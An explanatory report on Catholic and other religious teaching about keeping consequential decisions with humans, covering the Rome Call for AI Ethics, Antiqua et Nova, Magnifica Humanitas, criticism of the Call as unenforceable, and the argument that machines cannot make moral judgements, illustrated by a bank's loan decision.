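# Catholic and other religious teaching on keeping consequential decisions with humans

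## What has to stay with a human, and who speaks for a religion?

The Catholic Church and several other religious bodies teach that humans, not machines, must make certain decisions about people. The clearest example is the decision to kill. The Catholic record on artificial intelligence (AI) begins with the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a public pledge from February 2020. Its most authoritative text so far is *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal teaching letter from a pope) that Leo XIV released in May 2026.

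Pope Leo has warned that people risk growing used to entrusting algorithms with decisions that belong to human conscience alone, in remarks carried by the Polish broadcaster TVN24 in *Apel papieża w sprawie AI. "Istnieje ryzyko"*. In Catholic teaching, conscience is the judgement of reason by which a person recognises whether an act is right or wrong. The warning does not specify which decisions belong to conscience alone, or how much a machine has to do before a decision counts as entrusted to it.

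### One loan, three arrangements

A consequential decision is one that seriously affects a person's life, liberty, health, livelihood or standing. Examples include a judge's refusal of bail and, usually, a bank's answer to a loan application, but not a streaming service's choice of the next film. Loan decisions make a good test case because banks can organise them in very different ways.

Suppose a baker asks to borrow €20,000 to buy an oven. The bank's software compares her file with the records of past borrowers and estimates an 18 per cent risk that she will not repay.

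In the *advice* arrangement, a loan officer reads her file with that figure beside it. He notices two missed payments, rings her, and learns that she was in hospital that spring. He can lend or refuse, but he has to give his own reasons either way. This is decision support, in which a person examines the case, uses the system's output, and can decide against it.

Under *approval*, the software shows the officer a refusal with the letter already drafted, and the letter goes out when he clicks. Formally, a person has decided. Whether he really has depends on whether he has the file or only the score, whether he has twenty minutes or twenty seconds, and what happens to his career if he overrules the software and the baker defaults. The bank's procedure manual may not cover any of this. An officer with the file, enough time and the freedom to disagree comes close to giving the case the attention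 it would get under advice, but one with two hundred refusals to clear before lunch is only adding his signature to the software's decision.

In an *automatic decision*, the software refuses everyone above 15 per cent without an officer opening the file, and the baker has her letter within seconds. People still shaped the outcome by choosing the threshold and the records, but they made those choices for a whole class of applicants, and no person decided her case.

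Delegation means letting a system settle the matter. The automatic decision is open delegation, and approval can turn into delegation without anyone saying so. Human control separates good approval from bad. It is a person's real ability to understand, approve, change or stop what a system does. This control comes in degrees, so the baker learns very little from hearing that "a human is involved".

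Vatican officials set stricter limits on AI in some fields than in others. Their fullest treatment of the question before the encyclical is *Antiqua et Nova*, a note of January 2025. It says that decisions about treating patients "should never be delegated to AI", and that at work AI should "assist, not replace, human judgment". On scoring people in social and economic life, which includes the baker's loan, it repeats a milder sentence from Pope Francis, that "we should be cautious about delegating judgments to algorithms". That sentence alone does not rule out an automatic refusal. But the same passage also rejects using a person's past behaviour to deny them the chance to change. Read strictly, that would call into question much ordinary credit scoring, even when a human officer reviews the score carefully.

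The officials give the approval arrangement less direct attention. They come closest to it when they warn users against depending too much on AI for their decisions and insist that those who follow a system's results remain responsible for the power they have delegated.

### Who teaches in the Catholic Church, and with what weight

Catholics hold that the pope, and the bishops in communion with him, have authority to teach on faith and morals, though some teachings carry more authority than others. *Lumen Gentium*, a constitution issued by the Second Vatican Council in 1964, says that a pope's intention can be gauged from the kind of document he chooses, how often he repeats a teaching, and how he words it. None of the AI texts contains an infallible definition, the rare act by which a pope settles a doctrine irrevocably. They are either ordinary teaching or texts with less authority.

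The Spokesman-Review's *Pope, urging AI regulation, warns some weapons now beyond human control* (2026) describes encyclicals as one of the highest forms of teaching from a pope to the Church's 1.4 billion members. But not every statement in an encyclical carries the same authority. The Catholic bishops of the United States wrote in *The Challenge of Peace*, their 1983 letter on nuclear weapons, that moral principles bind everyone, while applying them to particular circumstances involves judgements on which people of good will can differ. By that standard, Leo's teaching that every person has dignity binds Catholics more strongly than his view that governments should slow AI development.

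A note comes from one or more dicasteries, the departments of the Holy See, which is the Church's central government. Two dicasteries issued *Antiqua et Nova* together: the Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith, which oversees Catholic teaching on faith and morals, and the Dicastery for Culture and Education. Francis approved the text at an audience on 14 January 2025 and ordered its publication, and the heads and secretaries of both departments signed it on 28 January. His approval gives the note real standing, but it remains the departments' document. A pope can make such a text his own act by approving it "in specific form", but the closing formula of *Antiqua et Nova* does not contain those words.

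Addresses and messages usually carry less weight. The pope gives an address to a particular audience, and the subject often depends on who they are. Three days before the encyclical came out, Leo told a conference on AI and the media that the Church's primary concern is the eternal salvation of every person, as Catholic Culture reported in *Contemplate Christ to understand God and man, Pope tells AI conference participants* (2026). On 30 October he told a Vatican gathering of AI researchers that the "most urgent" challenge was to identify international bodies that could put ethical principles into practice, according to Newsday's *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional* (2026). In the latest address in the record, on 2 December 2026, he encouraged Nobel Peace laureates, in Rome for a summit on nuclear threats, the climate and AI, to keep working so that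 AI "may become an instrument of peace", as quoted in Catholic Standard's *Pope Leo XIV urges Nobel laureates to ensure AI becomes 'an instrument'*.

A papal message is a written text for an occasion, which the pope need not attend. For example, at the "AI4Peace" conference at Rome's Pontifical Lateran University on 21 September 2026, Father Andrea Ciucci, chancellor of the Pontifical Academy for Life, read out a few lines from Leo. The Romanian channel Antena 3 relayed the story in *Papa Leon cere dezvoltarea unor noi sisteme AI care să conducă omenirea*. Messages for the World Day of Peace, which the Church has marked every 1 January since 1968, are more substantial. Leo's message for 2026, on a peace that is "unarmed and disarming", was about 3,000 words long. *A Call for an "Unarmed and Disarming" Peace* (Where Peter Is, 2026) dates its release to 8 December 2025, while *Pope Leo's Call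 for Peace* (Today's Catholic, 2026) gives 18 December.

A less authoritative text can gain authority when later documents repeat it. In June 2024, Francis told the leaders of the G7, the group of seven large industrial democracies, that a machine makes a technical choice while human beings are capable of deciding in their hearts. Seven months later, the two departments quoted the remark in *Antiqua et Nova*. The bishops at the Council told Catholics to treat such repetition as one sign of how much authority a teaching has.

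The Rome Call is a set of ethical commitments on AI that the Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican advisory body, launched with Microsoft, IBM and other first signatories. It falls outside this order of rank because it is a public promise by its signatories rather than Church teaching.

| Date | Document | Author | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2020 | Rome Call for AI Ethics | Pontifical Academy for Life and the first signatories | Public pledge, not Church teaching |
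| For 1 January 2024; in the Vatican newspaper on 14 December 2023 | Message for the 57th World Day of Peace | Francis | Message |
| 14 June 2024 | Speech to the G7 session on AI, Borgo Egnazia, Italy | Francis | Address |
| 28 January 2025; papal approval 14 January | *Antiqua et Nova* | Two Vatican departments | Note with papal approval |
| For 1 January 2026; release in December 2025 | Message on an "unarmed and disarming" peace | Leo XIV | Message |
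| 22 May 2026 | To the conference "Preserving Human Voices and Faces" | Leo XIV | Address |
| Signature 15 May 2026; release 25 May | *Magnifica Humanitas* | Leo XIV | Encyclical |
| By mid-September 2026 | Remarks on algorithms and conscience | Leo XIV | Spoken remarks |
| 21 September 2026 | To the AI4Peace conference, Rome | Leo XIV | Message |
| 30 October 2026 | To AI researchers at the Vatican | Leo XIV | Address |
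| 2 December 2026 | To Nobel Peace laureates | Leo XIV | Address |

The next Peace Message will return to the subject. The Vatican announced its theme on 11 August 2026 (Mares 2026, *Vatican announces 'disarming technology' will be theme of next World Day*). ICN's *60th World Day of Peace theme* gives it in full as "Disarming Technology, Serving Peace: Politics as Preventive Responsibility". The announcement has no teaching weight of its own.

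### How the two main texts are built

*Antiqua et Nova* takes its name from its opening phrase, about wisdom "both ancient and new". It has 117 numbered paragraphs in six parts. After a short introduction, the note discusses what engineers mean by "intelligence" and then, at greater length, what philosophers and theologians such as Aristotle and Thomas Aquinas have meant by it. The practical rules that come later depend on this account of human intelligence. The fourth part contains the general ethical teaching on responsibility for decisions made with AI. The fifth, which fills half of the note, covers society, personal relationships, the economy and labour, healthcare, education, misinformation, privacy, the environment, warfare, and the relationship with God. The sixth is a brief conclusion. The note is mainly for people who hand on the faith, such as parents, teachers, pastors and bishops,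 but also for anyone who believes that technology should serve the human person and the common good.

*Magnifica Humanitas* ("Magnificent Humanity") is much longer, at nearly 43,000 words. Leo signed it on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter "Magnifica Humanitas" of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). That 1891 letter by Leo XIII, on the condition of industrial workers, began the modern series of papal letters on society, work and politics that Catholics call Social Doctrine, and the date links AI to the industrial changes it addressed. The subtitle gives the new encyclical's theme as "safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence". Leo builds a wider argument about power around that theme, covering workers' rights, children's safety, the ownership of data, competition between AI companies, the weakening of international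 organisations, the profits of the arms industry and the conduct of war. An encyclical is teaching for the whole Church, but much of this one is addressed to people in public office. The Spokesman-Review reports appeals to world leaders for "robust legal frameworks, independent oversight, informed users" and for politicians who do not abdicate their responsibility. Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told the audience at the launch that firms like his need outside scrutiny.

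### Religions without a pope

Most religious bodies have no single office that can speak for all their members, so their statements on AI need to be read differently. Among Christians, these statements usually come from a synod or convention. In the Church of England's General Synod, bishops, clergy and lay members sit in three houses, debate motions and vote. A resolution records the view of that meeting. The Southern Baptist Convention in the United States also passes resolutions, but its congregations govern themselves and are not obliged to agree. Each Orthodox church teaches through its own synod of bishops. The Ecumenical Patriarch of Constantinople holds the first place of honour among Orthodox bishops but cannot legislate for the other churches.

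Jewish law develops largely through responsa, which are reasoned written answers by a rabbi or a rabbinic committee to legal questions. A responsum's force depends on the quality of its reasoning and on which communities accept its author. The Conservative movement, one of the large branches of American Judaism, has a Committee on Jewish Law and Standards, which works very differently from Rome. Six votes out of twenty-five are enough to validate a responsum, so the committee can approve two that contradict each other, as it did on homosexuality in December 2006. The local rabbi then chooses between them.

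A fatwa is a qualified scholar's opinion on a question of Islamic law, usually in reply to someone who asked. It is not normally binding, and a Sunni Muslim who doubts one scholar's answer can consult another. Councils of jurists carry more weight than a lone scholar. The International Islamic Fiqh Academy in Jeddah brings together jurists from many Muslim countries to issue joint resolutions, but it cannot compel anyone to follow them. Twelver Shia Muslims, by contrast, choose a senior jurist to follow and treat his rulings as binding on themselves.

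No person or body speaks for all Buddhists or all Hindus. The Dalai Lama has great authority among Tibetan Buddhists but no formal authority over a monk in Sri Lanka. Hindu teachers and heads of monasteries guide their own followers. A statement on AI from one of them is evidence of what a respected teacher thinks, and perhaps of what a lineage will come to hold, but nobody can cite it as the position of Hinduism.

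## What does the Rome Call for AI Ethics ask of those who sign it?

Catholic, Jewish, Muslim, Buddhist and Hindu leaders have signed the Rome Call for AI Ethics, as have Microsoft, IBM and a number of universities. Signatories commit to AI that is explainable, fair and secure, and for which someone is accountable, but they do not commit to keeping any particular decision with humans.

### How the Vatican and the companies came together

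Silicon Valley and the Vatican have been talking about AI for about a decade. According to Prof G Media's *How the World's Smallest Country Is Shaping the AI Debate*, a group of technology executives, including LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, wanted to warn the Church that AI was advancing fast and asked a French priest named Eric Salobir how to reach the Vatican. The resulting meeting was the first of the Minerva Dialogues, a yearly discussion between technologists and Church officials under the Dicastery for Culture and Education.

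The Call grew out of contacts around the Pontifical Academy for Life, whose traditional field is bioethics. According to the Jesuit magazine America (2025), Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who became Pope Francis's adviser on AI, gave a speech on AI ethics in 2018 with a senior Microsoft executive in the audience. Benanti is known for "algor-ethics", his term for building ethical principles into algorithms from the start. Archbishop Vincenzo Paglia, the Academy's president at the time, traced the partnership to friendships he had made with the heads of technology companies.

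Five people signed the Rome Call in Rome on 28 February 2020, the day after an Academy workshop on "the 'good' algorithm". The RenAIssance Foundation's *The First Signatories* lists them as Paglia, Microsoft's president Brad Smith, IBM's executive vice president John Kelly, Qu Dongyu of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), and Italy's innovation minister, Paola Pisano. David Sassoli, the president of the European Parliament, spoke that morning but is not listed.

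Francis set up the RenAIssance Foundation on 12 April 2021 to spread the Call. It is a non-profit body under Church law, based at the Academy, and the Holy See Press Office's *Cisco signs the Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2024) describes it as the Academy's "instrumental entity". Paglia presided over both bodies, as his successor, Monsignor Renzo Pegoraro, does now.

The Call is separate from the similarly named Rome Declaration of July 2026, which has different organisers and signatories. Catholic Culture's *Nobel laureates, Catholic prelates adopt Rome Declaration* (2026) reports that some 200 Nobel laureates, AI experts, former heads of state and prelates used the Declaration to warn against building AI into nuclear systems.

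### Ethics, education and rights

The Pontifical Academy for Life's *Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2020) covers three areas. Its ethics section draws on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and never mentions God or scripture, so signatories don't need to hold Catholic beliefs to accept the text. It calls for AI that includes every human being, serves the good of humankind and of each person, and helps care for the planet. Algorithms must not discriminate by race, sex, religion, birth or other status. People must know when they are dealing with a machine, and nobody may use AI to exploit them.

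The education area is mostly a programme for schools and governments, and a software company could hardly breach any of it. It covers curricula that combine the humanities with science and technology, equal access to schooling, lifelong learning for the elderly, and AI tools that help people with disabilities to learn and work. The Rome Call also includes continued access to offline services for older people as other services go digital.

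The Rome Call addresses decisions about people in its section on rights. It says it is essential to consider "some form of 'duty of explanation'". The wording is tentative and asks signatories only to consider such a duty. Systems should be able to give individuals information on the logic behind a decision, and their makers should consider how to make the algorithm's purpose understandable too. The Rome Call also asks for new forms of regulation for technologies that pose a higher risk to human rights, such as facial recognition.

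Even under a firm duty of explanation, the baker in the earlier loan example could have learned that two missed payments raised her risk score, but she still would not have had a loan officer who called her and heard about the hospital.

### Six principles and an automatic refusal

The Rome Call ends with six principles. The table applies them to the bank's automatic refusals, which no officer reviews. The website wording comes from the RenAIssance Foundation's *The call* and differs in places from the 2020 text.

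| Principle | 2020 text | Website summary | What the bank would have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | "in principle, AI systems must be explainable" | Systems "must be understandable to all" | Explain how the software scores applicants |
| Inclusion | Consider the needs of all, so that everyone can benefit and develop | No discrimination, because all have equal dignity | Keep the service open to every kind of applicant |
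| Responsibility ("accountability" on the website) | Those who design and deploy AI "must proceed with responsibility and transparency" | "there must always be someone who takes responsibility for what a machine does" | Name a manager who answers for the software |
| Impartiality | "do not create or act according to bias" | Neither follow nor create biases | Check the scores for bias |
| Reliability | Systems "must be able to work reliably" | "AI must be reliable" | Test the predictions against real repayments |
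| Security and privacy | Work securely and respect users' privacy | The same | Protect the baker's records |

None of the Rome Call's six principles reserves any decision for a human, so a bank that did everything in the last column could still refuse the baker without anyone reading her file.

Of the Rome Call's principles, responsibility comes closest to keeping decisions with humans, above all in the website's version. But a person can take responsibility for a machine's decision and still let the machine make it. The manager who chose the 15 per cent threshold can answer for ten thousand refusals, apologise for the bad ones and pay compensation without having judged a single case. Accountability settles who answers for a refusal afterwards, while human control has to exist before the letter goes out.

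The website version also binds signatories more firmly than the 2020 version, which Microsoft and IBM signed. In the 2020 version, the sponsors "express their desire to work together" to promote ethical AI as the principles define it. On the website, signatories "commit to follow and comply with" the principles.

In its introduction, the Rome Call describes a future in which technology supports human beings rather than gradually replacing them. But it presents this as a vision and sets no rule about who decides what.

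Three days before the Rome Call was signed, speakers at a Vatican press conference raised the idea of reserving decisions for humans (Holy See Press Office, *Press Conference for the presentation of the Workshop and Assembly*, 2020). Maria Chiara Carrozza, a professor of bio-engineering, told reporters that medicine "is a human prerogative" and that AI in medicine needs significant human intervention. Benanti asked what certainties people would need before they let a machine choose who gets treatment. He also said that algorithms can predict who will repay a loan much more accurately than a bank manager can.

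Benanti's remedy, algor-ethics, was to make judgements of good and bad computable, so that machines would work with ethical values as well as numerical ones. He wanted machines to support people without replacing them. But building good values into a machine is a different safeguard from having a person decide, and the better algor-ethics works, the weaker the practical case for having a person decide. Brian Green, an ethicist at Santa Clara University, raised a related worry at the time of the launch in Axios' *Catholic leaders call for ethical guidelines around AI* (2020). He was concerned that people who hand many of their decisions to automated systems may lose the skill of deciding well.

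In an address to signatories in January 2023, Francis called it unacceptable for anyone to entrust "the decision about someone's life and future" to an algorithm, the Vatican newspaper L'Osservatore Romano (2023) reported. That would rule out more than the Call does, perhaps including the baker's refusal, but neither the 2020 text nor the website's summary of the principles contains such a rule.

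### Who has signed since 2020

Universities were the first large group to follow. At a summit at the University of Notre Dame in Indiana on 26 and 27 October 2022, eight signed: Notre Dame, Florida, Navarra, Johannesburg, Chuo in Tokyo, SWPS in Warsaw, Schiller International in Madrid and the Catholic University of Croatia. According to the RenAIssance Foundation's *Mission Report* (2024), 28 universities sent people to the summit. Deans of Latin American universities signed on 21 September 2023, after meeting Francis.

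Jewish and Muslim leaders signed the Call at the Vatican on 10 January 2023. Chief Rabbi Eliezer Simha Weisz, a member of the Council of the Chief Rabbinate of Israel, was one of them. Sheikh Al Mahfoudh bin Bayyah signed on behalf of Sheikh Abdallah bin Bayyah, who headed the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace and chaired the United Arab Emirates' Fatwa Council. They signed the Call's general principles, which is a much smaller act than issuing a responsum or a fatwa. Justin Welby, then Archbishop of Canterbury, endorsed the Call in 2024 (Vatican News, 2024).

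The largest interreligious signing took place in Hiroshima's Peace Memorial Park on 10 July 2024. The Holy See Press Office's *AI Ethics for Peace* (2024) counts eleven world religions, sixteen new signatories and more than 150 participants over two days. Buddhist, Hindu, Zoroastrian and Bahá'í leaders took part alongside Christians, Jews and Muslims. The organisers, who included the Academy, Religions for Peace Japan and a commission of the Israeli Chief Rabbinate, also issued a Hiroshima Appeal for an immediate end to all armed conflicts. A further document from the meeting argued that the governance of generative AI needs continuing work from everyone involved.

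The religious leaders who signed the Call in Hiroshima did not bind ordinary believers by doing so, so their signatures don't show that its platform is "representative of most people on the planet", as Vatican press officers claimed. The press officers reasoned that 85 per cent of people identify with a religious tradition and that leaders of all major religions had signed.

Large companies have joined at a rate of about one a year. Chuck Robbins signed for the network company Cisco on 24 April 2024, followed by the chipmaker Qualcomm on 13 June 2025 and the business-software company Salesforce on 27 October 2025. In late November 2026, Salesforce was the latest company signing in the news on the RenAIssance Foundation's home page. Smaller organisations have also joined, including a reference group of the Canadian Council of Churches on 15 October 2024, which cited the weaponisation of AI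 among its concerns, and the Roya Institute, a human rights organisation, in January 2026.

Salesforce, which has signed the Call, sells AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by taking actions themselves. Its president, Sabastian Niles, said in the RenAIssance Foundation's *Salesforce signs the Rome Call for AI Ethics* that humans and agents must "work together responsibly, transparently, and with purpose". The Call does not limit what such an agent may decide without a person.

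### What signing has changed

The RenAIssance Foundation's *Join Us* sets out the conditions for organisations that want to join the Call. An organisation should have size, credibility and influence, and a history of concrete work on AI ethics. It must not have adopted policies or taken actions incompatible with the Call's principles. After joining, it has to make concrete commitments to apply the principles, promote them among its partners, give the Call visibility and report on its initiatives. In return, it joins a network and gets a place on the website.

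The duty to report is the only one of these that could let outsiders check a signatory's conduct, but the foundation's conditions include no deadline or format for reports and no requirement to publish them. They also provide for no auditor, no penalty and no way to suspend or remove a member, and any enforcement would fall to the foundation, which also recruits the members.

The foundation's report for October 2022 to October 2023 lists signings, conferences, Benanti's appointment to a UN advisory body on AI, and three promotional videos that Brad Smith shared on his social media. It also describes research on the use of AI in managing migration, which involves many consequential decisions. It does not mention any signatory changing a product or refusing a sale, and the foundation's news pages list no withdrawals or expulsions.

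The companies present signing as confirmation of what they already do. Robbins said that the principles align with Cisco's "core belief" about trust, and Niles spoke of "deepening" an existing commitment. Paglia had already described partners as "confirming their own practices" in 2020. The companies may be sincere, but these statements don't show whether signing changed what they do.

In August 2025 the Guardian and two partner outlets reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store vast numbers of intercepted Palestinian phone calls. According to Access Now's *Joint letter to Microsoft regarding Israeli military use of Azure cloud*, sources in the unit alleged that it had used the data to identify bombing targets in Gaza, partly in combination with AI-assisted targeting systems.

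Microsoft's *statement on the issues relating to technology services in Israel and Gaza* (2025) explained that an earlier company review had found no Israeli military use that violated Microsoft's terms of service. After the new reports, the company opened another review, and on 25 September it disabled some of the services. Human rights groups wanted more, and in Human Rights Watch's *Microsoft Should Avoid Contributing to Rights Abuses* (2025) they urged the company to suspend all business that contributes to grave abuses by Israeli military and government bodies. Amnesty International pointed out that Microsoft still supplied other products to Israel's defence ministry.

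Microsoft judged the matter by its contract with the customer, while the campaigners judged it in terms of human rights and international crimes. The Rome Call would have been hard to apply anyway. Its privacy principle protects "users", and the Palestinians on those phone calls were not users of Azure. The broader ethics passage, which demands that AI serve and protect human beings, fits the allegations better, but the RenAIssance Foundation has no procedure for applying it to a member. The foundation's *Press release* archive has no entries between Qualcomm's signature in June 2025 and Salesforce's in October.

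### The charge of moral cover

Critics had predicted trouble from the Call's first week. Jay Richards (2020), a senior fellow at the Discovery Institute, thought that Church bodies were "off to a rocky start" on AI. Others used the term "ethics washing", which means making fine promises to deflect criticism and hold off regulation. The Next Web's *Vatican’s AI ethics plan lacks the legal restrictions it needs* (2020) makes this case at most length. It argues that Microsoft already professed the same values, and that technology companies saw new rules coming and wanted to shape them. It says that trusting the signatories without legal enforcement would be "an act of blind faith".

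Meredith Whittaker, co-founder of the AI Now Institute, told Axios that companies need binding, detailed policies. Her institute wanted them to open their technology to outside researchers and protect employees who report wrongdoing, but the Call contains neither measure. Fortune (2020) also predicted complaints about vagueness and weak enforcement, and noted that Google, Facebook and Amazon had not signed.

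Before the signing, Paglia told reporters that the Academy was entering no exclusive partnership and sponsoring nothing, and that the Call was "not an official text of the Academy" but a set of shared commitments. The Academy would work up to a point, "without naivety", with partners who were serious and even willing to bear costs. On the day of the signing, the Academy called the text a first step, in the RenAIssance Foundation's *The Call for AI Ethics was signed in Rome* (2020). When Salesforce joined, Pegoraro likewise said that abstract principles were not enough and that signatories had to put ethics into practice.

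The executives defended the partnership on other grounds. IBM's Dario Gil said at the 2023 signing that "we need all the help we can get" to align AI with human values, according to *North Star*, an article from the US bishops' conference. Helen McClenahan reported that Smith told an audience at Microsoft that some people disliked the Church's teachings or found a tie to one religion too narrow. He replied that the Church and the company are both universal, which addresses the complaint about religion but not the one about enforcement. Kelly, signing for IBM, expected society to trust AI more once people saw companies build it on ethics. The critics feared the companies would gain that trust too easily.

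The critics were right that nobody can enforce the pledge. They had less support for their claim that it would help companies escape the law. They wrote within days of the signing, so they could only predict its effects, and none of them names a law that the Call weakened. The drafters had also called legal regulation indispensable "in some cases".

Paglia's mention of costs suggests it would be fairer to ask whether any signatory has given something up because of the Call. Microsoft gave something up in September 2025, when it cut off services to a military customer, but it was responding to journalists' findings.

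## Why does Catholic teaching say that a machine cannot make a moral judgement?

According to Catholic teaching, a moral judgement requires an understanding of what is good, a free will and a conscience, and no AI system has these, however sensible its answers look. This incapacity argument, which concerns what machines are, is the most ambitious reason the Church offers for having a loan officer read the baker's file. The Rome Call does not settle whether the officer has to. The Church also argues from responsibility and mercy, and those arguments might hold even if a machine could judge well.

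### The argument in seven steps

The two Vatican departments never set out the argument as a proof in *Antiqua et Nova*. Its pieces lie scattered through the note and its footnotes, and Francis supplied the last steps in his speech to the G7. Put together, they run roughly like this:

1. To make a moral judgement, someone has to understand what is good in the case at hand and be free to follow conscience.
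2. Humans can do this because they have an intellect and a will, which belong to the soul and which they exercise through a living body and a personal history.
3. An AI system produces its outputs by computing on data.
4. Computing on data, however complex, never amounts to understanding, freedom or conscience.
5. So an AI system cannot make a moral judgement, even when its output matches what a good person would have said.
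6. Some decisions about people call for a moral judgement.
7. So a human being has to make those decisions.

Hardly anyone disputes that AI systems compute. The philosophical quarrel is mostly about step 4, the claim that computing can never amount to understanding.

Step 6 gets less attention than it needs. People rely on smoke alarms rather than night watchmen, even though an alarm makes no judgement about the danger of fire. The conclusion follows only if "call for a moral judgement" means that somebody must actually judge the case, not just that the result should be the one a good judge would have reached. A person who cares only about results can therefore accept everything up to step 5 and still hand the decision to the machine.

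### What Aquinas adds

The departments take their account of intelligence from Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian. Aquinas distinguished intellect, the direct grasp of a truth, from reason, the step-by-step movement from one truth to another. He saw them as two ways a single intelligence operates. Intellect comes first, because an argument has to start from something the thinker already sees to be true.

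The loan officer uses both. He reasons when he compares dates. The baker missed two payments in spring, when she was in hospital, and paid on time before and after, so illness probably explains the gap. He also sees that it would be unfair to treat an illness as carelessness. He couldn't calculate that from her payment record, but without that understanding he wouldn't know what the record was evidence of.

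The departments allow that people may speak of machines "thinking" if they mean calculative thinking, but add that human thought is creative and "eludes programming". This contrast is harder to apply to present systems than it appears. In a footnote, the departments liken Aquinas's distinction between intellect and reason to the fast and slow thinking described by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, but neural networks are good at fast recognition, whether of a face or of a shadow on a scan. The departments also observe that most current AI relies on statistical inference rather than logical deduction. If intellect were only quick recognition without explicit steps, machines would already have it. Aquinas meant more by the word: knowing what a thing is, and knowing that a claim about it is true. So the Catholic position has to be that software recognises patterns without understanding them,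 which returns the argument to step 4.

### Does a judge need a body?

In Catholic teaching, body and soul form one nature, and people ordinarily come to know things only with the body's help. A human mind grows through experiences such as illness, friendship, quarrels and reconciliations, while an AI system learns from large datasets, including records of other people's experiences. The departments conclude that no device working only with data can match first-hand experience.

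This is plausible as an account of how humans become wise. A nurse who has sat with dying patients knows something she could not have learned from their charts. But it cannot prove that a being without a body is unable to judge, because the Church teaches that angels have intelligence and will but no bodies, and that some of them freely chose evil. So in Catholic teaching, a moral agent does not need a human body or a childhood. The argument that machines cannot judge depends instead on the intellect and will, which the Church regards as spiritual powers, so putting the software into a robot with cameras and hands would not change the Catholic answer.

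Alexander Filipović, a professor of social ethics at the University of Vienna, questioned the account of the body in a May 2025 commentary for Santa Clara University's Markkula Center. He admired the departments for describing humans as bodily and social beings, but asked whether anyone can consider bodies and relationships apart from technology, since people have always used tools in approaching what is true and good. In his view, relationships with machines also change how people see themselves and the world, and might help them towards the truth.

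Filipović's criticism is an argument against the idea that human judgement is pure until technology contaminates it. The officer in the advice arrangement already thinks with a risk score in front of him, as his predecessor thought with a ledger. But the criticism does not show that the score or the ledger judges anything. If Filipović is right, the Church still has to work out more fully which tools improve a person's judgement and which gradually weaken it.

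### Conscience and freedom

The departments say that only the human is "truly a moral agent", meaning someone who decides freely, is morally responsible for those decisions and accepts their consequences. They add that only a human is self-aware enough to listen to conscience and follow it.

Conscience here is more than a store of rules. A person who knows the bank's lending policy can still recognise that applying it today would be wrong, and then has to choose whether to act on that. Software can contain a rule for making exceptions, and a language model can write fluently about why an exception is fair, but the departments claim that neither system is under an obligation or could be guilty of ignoring one.

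Leo XIV took the same position in *Magnifica Humanitas*, teaching that AI has no moral conscience (paragraph 99) and that moral judgement is not calculation (paragraph 198). *Magnifica Humanitas: A comprehensive reading*, a 2026 commentary, traces the encyclical's doctrine to the departments' distinction between what machines do and what the human mind is. The encyclical ranks higher than the departments' text, but its rank alone doesn't supply the missing argument for step 4.

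### Choosing and deciding

In his speech to the G7 leaders, published in the Vatican's *Participation of the Holy Father Francis in the G7 at Borgo Egnazia* (2024), Francis said that machines choose, while humans can decide in their hearts. He said that a machine picks among several possibilities by fixed criteria or statistical inference. He described a decision as the more strategic part of a choice, one that demands a practical evaluation, and connected it with *phronesis*, the Greek philosophers' word for practical wisdom.

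The bank's software chooses in this sense when it compares an 18 per cent risk with a 15 per cent limit and selects "refuse". An officer is deciding when she considers two questions that the software does not: whether the limit makes sense for a woman just out of hospital, and whether the bank ought to care about anything besides repayment.

Francis distinguished AI from ordinary tools such as a knife, which stays under the control of whoever holds it. He said an AI system can adapt to its task and, if designed to, make choices independently of the person using it. He therefore asked for a space of proper human control over those choices, and said that human dignity depends on it.

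He gave two reasons for thinking that machine choices miss something. First, an algorithm works by algebra, so it can examine only what people have put into numerical form. Second, a system that predicts a prisoner's behaviour from predetermined categories cannot allow for the fact that people develop and may surprise everyone. The second reason is weaker than it sounds, because a forecaster can state how often people with similar records confound expectations. An 18 per cent risk of default is also an 82 per cent chance of repayment. The figure doesn't show whether this baker will repay, and the officer doesn't know either. But the officer can ring her, learn something that was never in the data, and decide that she deserves a chance despite the odds.

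Francis also told the leaders that generative AI is not really generative, since it rearranges what it finds and develops no new concepts. That claim is about what software can do, so better software could prove it wrong. The distinction between choosing and deciding would still hold, because a program could invent a new concept without having weighed the concept's purpose.

Francis's distinction between choosing and deciding implies that keeping a human in the process may not be enough, because people often merely choose. An officer with two hundred refusals to clear in a morning applies the limit just as the software does, and in Francis's terms he has chosen without deciding.

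### The trouble with "currently"

*Antiqua et Nova* says in paragraph 32 that AI "cannot currently replicate moral discernment", which is a claim about its present abilities. The tenth footnote is about the nature of AI, and says that even a future artificial general intelligence, a system able to do any intellectual task a human can, "would still remain functional in nature" however intelligent it appeared.

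The sentence containing "currently" makes an empirical claim. Researchers can test it by giving AI systems hard cases, comparing their answers with those of thoughtful people, and changing the details to see whether the answers respond to the morally relevant ones. The claim would become false if a later system did well enough on these tests.

Such work exists, with mixed results. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025), Danica Dillion and colleagues asked Americans to rate moral advice from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, and from the New York Times column "The Ethicist". Participants rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. These ratings measure how the advice struck readers, who may find advice persuasive even when it is wrong.

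Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder tested consistency instead, in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025). In moral dilemmas, the models favoured inaction more strongly than human participants did. Most of the models also leaned towards answering "no", a bias the human participants did not show, so rewording a question could reverse the advice. Someone who understands a dilemma should give the same advice whether the question is "should I stay?" or "should I leave?". The models dated from 2024 and newer ones may do better, which makes it difficult to base a lasting rule on what AI cannot currently do.

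No such result could support or refute the footnote, because it makes a metaphysical claim about what understanding is. Only a philosophical or theological argument can do that. The departments object in principle to judging intelligence by a system's responses "regardless of how those responses are generated". This is their objection to the Turing test, which counts a machine as intelligent if people cannot tell its behaviour from a human's. It would apply equally to a perfect score on every moral test, since the score would still be based only on the system's responses.

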